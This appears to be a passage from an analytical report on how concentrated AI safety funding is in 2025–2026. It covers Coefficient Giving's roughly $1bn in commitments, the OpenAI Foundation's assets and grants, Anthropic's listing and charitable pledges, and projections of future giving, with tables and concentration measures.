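| Spring 2026 | About $1bn | AI and biosecurity |
| May 2026 | About $1bn from Good Ventures, plus other donors' money | AI |
| September 2026 | More than $1bn | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

In the March letter, the CEO wrote that Coefficient Giving hoped its AI giving would grow but was willing to give less in 2026 if its staff could use the time to start organisations that would need more money later. The May figure comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a member of its AI staff.

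By September, Coefficient was on track to commit more than $1bn to AI safety, not including its biosecurity grants, which it listed separately at more than $150m so far that year. Manifund describes its $1bn figure as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient's commitments suggest the figure is a reasonable estimate for AI safety alone and may be low.

Coefficient says it committed $352m in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. On 1 November, the public database showed only $286.9m for 2026, with $240.6m from the main AI fund and $46.3m from the GCR Opportunities Fund. Coefficient's share would be 25% instead of 54% if its giving were counted only from the database and compared with the amounts Manifund expects from other funders.

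Adding the known missing grants raises the database total to about $527m. The 2026 share therefore depends heavily on a figure that outsiders can't yet check grant by grant.

Reports of Coefficient's total giving don't fully agree with the plan. Smith reported that it was on track to give $2bn to all causes in 2026, and TNW reported that roughly half of this was for GiveWell's recommended charities. That would leave about $1bn for everything else, too little for the planned $150m for biosecurity and more than $1bn of AI grants. The $2bn figure is probably too low, because chief executive Alexander Berger told Smith that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025, when it directed over $1bn.

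Much of the $1bn will also reach grantees after 2026. If Coefficient pays Redwood and Epoch in equal yearly instalments, about $80m of those two awards will be paid in later years. Counting only the first instalments would lower Coefficient's expected share from 54% to 52%, but a full count of payments would also have to include money due in 2026 on older grants.

It is also unclear how to count Coefficient's investments in companies. In October 2026, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would normally keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. According to Manifund, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity, to avoid a financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies they support. On its website, the foundation puts the expected value of these investments at hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

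FTX's investment in Anthropic is excluded because FTX kept the shares. That reason doesn't apply here, since Good Ventures gives up the money, much as it would with a grant. But the same money could appear in two totals, as funding for an AI safety company and as a donation to global health. A count of AI safety funding should include only the investment, and only if the company's main work is safety.

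### Moskovitz and Tuna's share

The shares above include all of Coefficient's giving, but some of its money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2025 these other donors provided more than $200m, more than double the year before, of the roughly $1bn that Coefficient directed to all causes. Moskovitz and Tuna's share that year was 72% if they provided all of the $409m, or 58% if other donors provided a fifth of it. The 58% figure is only illustrative, because the other donors may have preferred other causes and some of their gifts may not be in the database.

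For 2026, the couple's total should also include Moskovitz's gifts of $29m to SFF's grant round and about $5m to Lightcone Commons. The table adds these gifts to different versions of Coefficient's $1bn and uses Manifund's expected total of $1.85bn for all 13 funders.

| Assumption about the $1bn | Moskovitz and Tuna ($m) | All donors ($m) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from Good Ventures and all for AI safety | 1,034 | 1,852 | 56% |
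| $150m of it for biosecurity | 884 | 1,702 | 52% |
| A fifth of it from other donors | 834 | 1,852 | 45% |
| Both of the last two assumptions | 714 | 1,702 | 42% |

The evidence best supports the first row. The staff member who wrote the May post expected about $1bn for AI from Good Ventures alone, and the September post counted biosecurity separately. Each additional $100m from Good Ventures would raise the couple's share by about two percentage points. But if Coefficient's "more than $1bn" includes large gifts from the donors it advises, the share could be below half.

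### Two large funders or one larger one

In July 2026 an adviser to large donors argued that two funders of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as big. The adviser wanted Coefficient to stay the same size but have several large competitors.

The next table applies the argument to Manifund's 2025 figures in two scenarios. In the first, Coefficient's $409m doubles. In the second, it stays the same and another organisation, funded by a different donor, also gives $409m. Coefficient and Longview each count as one donor.

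| Funding in 2025 | Total ($m) | Largest-donor share | Two-donor share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual amounts | 566 | 72% | 83% | 5,400 |
| One Coefficient, twice as big | 975 | 84% | 90% | 7,100 |
| Two Coefficients of the same size | 975 | 42% | 84% | 3,600 |

The last two rows add the same amount of money, but the second funder halves both the largest-donor share and the HHI. The two-donor share stays close to its actual level, so it would not reflect most of the benefit. If Moskovitz and Tuna funded both organisations, grantees would have another place to apply, but the couple's share would still be 84%.

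The adviser claimed that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's 2025 figures mostly support this. Coefficient gave nearly 12 times as much as SFF and 14 times as much as Macroscopic, but only about seven times as much as Longview. In 2026, Coefficient expects to give five times as much as Longview's target and ten times as much as Astralis or Macroscopic.

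The size of this gap matters more to the adviser than the number of funders. A field is too concentrated if no one else could become a grantee's main funder when the largest one leaves. Resolution is a grantee in this position. Replacing even the guaranteed $108m would take nearly all of the $110m that Longview, SFF and AISTOF together gave in 2025, unless the payments were spread over several years.

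Coefficient Giving agrees that its share is high and has asked other donors to join the field. In the September post, it said it was expanding because many experts expected AI powerful enough to transform society to arrive sooner than they had previously thought, and because much urgent work still lacked funding. It also expected a wave of new philanthropy. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considered money more valuable to them then than it would be two years later.

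If the new donors arrive, Coefficient's grants could leave more organisations ready to use the new donors' money, and Coefficient's share could fall later. Until then, these grants make the field more dependent on Coefficient. The May post acknowledged that money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient's own. Some good organisations had funding gaps because they were looking for other donors, while others were waiting for Coefficient's staff to re-evaluate them.

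The adviser doubted that any large funder could more than double its giving each year. Coefficient's AI commitments slightly more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026, so it has already exceeded that limit in this field. But Coefficient describes staff time as its main constraint. The May post estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30m in the first year, and that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

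Manifund argues that it is easier to give budgets to many part-time grantmakers than to expand a foundation with full-time staff. Its programme is too small to test this approach as an alternative to Coefficient. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2m, and the $5m it hoped to raise for 2026 is about 0.3% of the giving it expects for the whole field.

Coefficient has put more effort into advising other donors. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to lead its advisory work. Donors who follow its advice lower Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the money, but they don't provide the independent judgement that Coefficient wanted from a second large funder.

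## Money from AI company shares, 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving expected new philanthropy partly because shares in OpenAI and Anthropic had become extremely valuable. A foundation, seven founders and thousands of employees own many of these shares and have promised much of their value to charity. By late 2026 the promises were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but outsiders could still trace only very small grants to AI safety organisations.

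### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. In 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and gave the non-profit a 26% stake, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. At the end of 2025 it held shares worth $140.2bn and rights to further shares worth $26.8bn, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total of $167bn made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

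The stake has probably risen in value since. Investors valued OpenAI at $852bn in March 2026 and $1.25tn in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 26% stake would be worth $325bn at the November valuation, but the Foundation's percentage is probably lower now because OpenAI has issued many new shares since the restructuring. The Foundation can't yet sell its shares on an exchange because OpenAI delayed its stock market listing.

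Very little of this wealth reached AI safety organisations before 2026. The non-profit paid out about $7.6m in 2024, including $950,000 for research at Berkeley and $1m for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which then administered the Frontier Model Forum's fund. In 2025 it gave about $41m, of which $40.5m went to 208 community non-profits, according to Observer. That leaves about $0.5m for everything else, so Manifund's figure of zero for the Foundation's AI safety giving that year is too low by at most that amount.

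In March 2026 the Foundation said it would invest at least $1bn within the year. It had already pledged $25bn, with no published schedule, for health and what it calls AI resilience. The AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130m in AI resilience grants. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

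It has published more about its other work:

- $250m to help workers and economies adapt to AI, which The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* reported in May
- more than $125m for health and biology datasets, announced by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*
- $50m for 163 community non-profits, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)
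- a $50m partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services

The first three total $425m, more than three times the known AI resilience amount. The $250m for workers is separate from Manifund's estimate of the Foundation's AI safety giving for 2026, which is also $250m. Manifund based that estimate on the $130m and the Foundation's statement that more would follow.

By late September the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815m across all programmes but paid out only about $200m, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. If it had paid the same proportion of its AI resilience grants, recipients would have had about $32m (this report's calculation). By early December it had approved $1bn in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The Foundation therefore met its target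 for commitments, but these totals don't separate AI safety from other causes.

OpenAI the company, not the OpenAI Foundation, contributed $7.5m to the UK-run Alignment Project in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledge

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of the documents for a stock market listing. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading in November. The listing valued the company at a record $1.5tn, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Its valuation in May was $965bn (Ruwitch, 2026).

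Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge the Associated Press valued at $112bn at the listing price. The shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* support that figure. The founders held about 1.70bn shares on 30 September, and we calculate that 80% of these would be worth $113bn at $83 each, or slightly less after the founders' sales in the listing.

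Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell just over 3.3m shares, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. That is only about 1.4% of an average founder's holding. At the final price, they would have received about $1.9bn in total before tax. This is roughly what all 13 funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026, but the founders have not announced that they will donate the proceeds.

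The founders could give away most of their ordinary shares and still keep much of their control over Anthropic, because a company they jointly own holds a special share with 50.1% of the general votes and no economic value. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes Anthropic shares already held by two charities.

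### Employee gifts and the company's match

In 2025, before the listing, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by staff who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2m each. The whole buyback was worth several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. If participants had donated a tenth of it, all causes together would have received tens of millions of dollars.

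The pledges are much larger. Employees promised shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic agreed to add three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. It has reserved more than 550m shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at about $23bn and the company's match at $53bn, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. These figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to one.

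Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later. One provider, Daffy, already works with Anthropic, and its chief executive told the Associated Press that AI workers "are giving now". But totals of charitable gifts can include transfers to these accounts years before any organisation receives a grant. TechCrunch's estimate doesn't separate money already in the accounts from shares that employees have only pledged.

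Anthropic also set aside 5% of its shares for its Public Benefit Fund. These nearly 850m shares were worth about $80bn at $95 each. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it may give money to charities or pay groups harmed by automation directly, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. Its first commitment was $200m to study AI's effects on workers. Since Anthropic owns the fund, the fund's grants would count as company money under the rule used here for donors' shares of giving. The matched gifts are harder to classify because the company provides the shares but employees choose the recipients.

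Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reported that about 20% of Anthropic was dedicated to public benefit. The separate amounts add up to nearly 18%: 5% in the fund, about 8% pledged by the founders, 3% from the match and 1.4% pledged by employees.

### How much has reached AI safety organisations

The next table separates promises, assets set aside, and grants. The values are from different dates, so the rows should not be added together.

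| Source of money | Pledged | Set aside or reserved | Grants to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn for health and AI resilience | $167bn in shares and rights, end of 2025 | $1.95m in 2024; over $130m in AI resilience grants being finalised in June 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | Unknown | None confirmed |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23bn | Unknown | None confirmed |
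| Anthropic's match | – | Over 550m shares, about $53bn | None confirmed |
| Public Benefit Fund | – | Nearly 850m shares, about $80bn | None confirmed |

Despite the label "none confirmed", Anthropic's founders and employees may have given to AI safety privately or through advisers such as Longview. An adviser's total could already include such gifts. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employee money will go to AI safety research and organisations connected with effective altruism. Organisations working on other causes, including global poverty and animal welfare, also expect some of it, and at least one co-founder plans to donate to a US savings programme for children.

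Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash charitable expense. Such an expense records the value of shares a company gives or promises. It is not evidence of a grant, because a charity may not spend any money until long afterward.

### The estimate of $37bn a year

The best-known estimate of future giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 essay, she put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370bn. Her estimate assumes that they will give away 10% of this each year:

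370 × 0.10 = $37bn a year

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, later predicted about $40bn a year in donations if both companies listed their shares. TNW considered this a restatement of Ransohoff's model by the organisation likely to benefit most from it, so it shouldn't count as an independent estimate. Berger pointed out that even this amount would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

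Both figures cover all causes and depend on share prices. Ransohoff thought the total could approach $100bn if valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger percentage. If the assets doubled to $740bn, donors would need to pay out 13.5% to reach $100bn (our calculation). Share prices have risen since her essay. In November, the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the founders' pledge, and the employees' gifts with the company match were worth up to $510bn. A 10% payout on that would be $51bn a year.

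The payout rate is the weakest part of the estimate. The OpenAI Foundation committed $1bn for its first large year of giving, only 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expected AI donors to feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that distributing this much money is hard. The Foundation's AI resilience team, for example, had only three publicly named members by November.

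The table applies three payout rates to Ransohoff's $370bn and keeps the OpenAI Foundation's assets fixed at $167bn. It assumes that 13% of the giving goes to AI safety, because $130m of the Foundation's $1bn is for AI resilience. This money is added to the $1,602m that Manifund expects from the other 12 funders in 2026. All the percentage shares were calculated for this report.

| Yearly payout | Giving to all causes ($bn) | AI safety part ($bn) | Coefficient's share | Largest donor and its share |
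|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 53% | Coefficient, 53% |
| 5% | 18.5 | 2.4 | 25% | OpenAI Foundation, 27% |
| 10% | 37.0 | 4.8 | 16% | OpenAI Foundation, 34% |

The 13% is a rough assumption, because AI resilience includes work outside AI safety and Anthropic's donors may have different priorities. But at a payout as high as $37bn, even 5% would provide $1.85bn for AI safety, as much as Manifund's expected total for 2026.

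In all three rows, Coefficient's share is lower than the 62% it would have without this money. But the largest donor's share rises between the second and third rows, because the OpenAI Foundation replaces Coefficient as the largest donor. Funding would be less diverse if the Foundation paid out 10% while Anthropic's founders and employees delayed their giving, because the Foundation would then give $2.2bn to AI safety, 58% of the total.

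### Coefficient's projected share for 2026

Manifund's table for 2026 includes none of this potential giving except an estimated $250m from the OpenAI Foundation. With that estimate, Coefficient's share is 54%, since it expects to give $1bn of a total of about $1.85bn. The next table recalculates the share after replacing the $250m with the $130m the Foundation described in June, and then with zero. Each funder counts as one donor. The last column subtracts $150m from Coefficient's amount in case its $1bn for catastrophic risks includes biosecurity.

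| OpenAI Foundation ($m) | All funders ($m) | Coefficient's share | Two-donor share | HHI | Coefficient's share without $150m for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,852 | 54% | 67% | 3,300 | 50% |
| 130 | 1,732 | 58% | 69% | 3,600 | 54% |
| 0 | 1,602 | 62% | 75% | 4,200 | 59% |

The 58% in the second row is the best estimate, because the $130m is the only figure the Foundation itself has given and, like Coefficient's $1bn, it refers to commitments. The Foundation may have approved more AI safety grants since June, which would lower Coefficient's share. But if half of the $130m is for biological defences, cybersecurity and young people, Coefficient's share would be 60%. The figures in the last column are probably too low, since Coefficient's AI plan seems to exclude biosecurity.

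Some money also appears twice in Manifund's table. The overlaps involve BlueDot ($11m), the LTFF ($2.8m) and AISTOF, which gave $2.8m through Manifund by 1 November. Removing all three amounts from the total would raise Coefficient's share by only half a percentage point.

Anthropic's founders and employees, who are not in the table, could have a larger effect. With the OpenAI Foundation at $130m, they would have to give another $268m to AI safety in 2026 to bring Coefficient's share down to half. That is just over 1% of the employees' estimated pledges, but the restrictions on their shares make giving that much unlikely this year.

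### Many donors, two share prices

If Anthropic's employees begin giving in 2027, the field could gain hundreds of new donors. This would lower the largest-donor share and give organisations more people to ask for support. But share prices would affect all these donors at the same time, and the measures of concentration don't reflect that.

In a hypothetical field, one donor gives $1,000m a year and ten others give $60m each, all from wealth unrelated to AI companies. A hundred shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic then begin giving $10m each. They give a fixed percentage of their wealth, so their donations halve if share prices halve.

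| | Before the shareholders give | With the shareholders | After share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor ($m) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten other donors ($m) | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 100 AI shareholders ($m) | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total ($m) | 1,600 | 2,600 | 2,100 |
| Largest-donor share | 63% | 38% | 48% |
| HHI | 4,050 | 1,550 | 2,350 |

The shareholders' donations reduced the largest donor's share of funding from 63% to 38%. By that measure, the field depends much less on any one donor, and no shareholder provides more than 0.4% of the money. But the fall in share prices removes $500m, or 19% of the field's income, as much as it would lose if the largest donor halved its giving. The field is still better off than before the shareholders began giving, unless its organisations have hired staff or made other plans that depend on the full $2,600m.

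The effect can also be calculated for less extreme cases. Suppose that *n* donors give equal amounts, and that each donor's giving has a standard deviation of σ, expressed as a percentage of its average. If the correlation between any two donors is ρ, the standard deviation of their combined giving is:

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

If 100 donors' giving each has a standard deviation of 50%, the standard deviation of their combined giving depends on the correlation between them, ρ. It is 5% when ρ is zero and the donors' giving varies independently, 45% when ρ is 0.8, and 50% when ρ is one and their giving rises and falls together. A hundred donors with highly correlated fortunes therefore provide hardly more stability than a single donor.

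Giving might fall less than share prices. The OpenAI Foundation currently commits 0.6% of its wealth, so if its stake halved, it could still give $1bn by raising that share to 1.2%. Employees who have sold their shares and put the cash or other investments in a donor-advised fund are also protected from a fall in the share price. A fall would most affect donors who promise a fixed number of shares and those who already give as much as they can afford.

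Anthropic's founders belong to the first group. At the $61.5bn valuation used in the 2025 buyback, their pledge would have been worth roughly $4.6bn rather than $112bn, ignoring shares issued since then. The Public Benefit Fund's value could rise even faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's valuation rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share. At that price the fund would be worth about $148bn, more than twice its value at the listing (arithmetic).

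Existing donors have also invested in these companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025. Tallinn also has a stake in Anthropic. If a fifth of the largest donor's money in the example also depended on AI shares, the fall in share prices would reduce the field's income by 23% instead of 19%.

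TNW argued that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when the case for scrutiny became stronger. This would be true if prices fell after a serious accident. If they fell because AI progress had slowed, some safety work might become less urgent. A fall for purely financial reasons would probably resemble the collapse of FTX, which cut off grants without changing how much safety work was needed.

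The source of the money also matters to organisations that test or criticise AI models. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company whose models many of them examine, so they could become less independent if it replaced Coefficient as their main funder. Anthropic's employees choose charities individually, but their wealth depends on the company's success. Astralis already refuses such money.

More donors may not mean many more people to assess grants, because new funders sometimes hire from existing ones. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its health work, and Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, joined the foundation in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences had not named his successor by 1 November.
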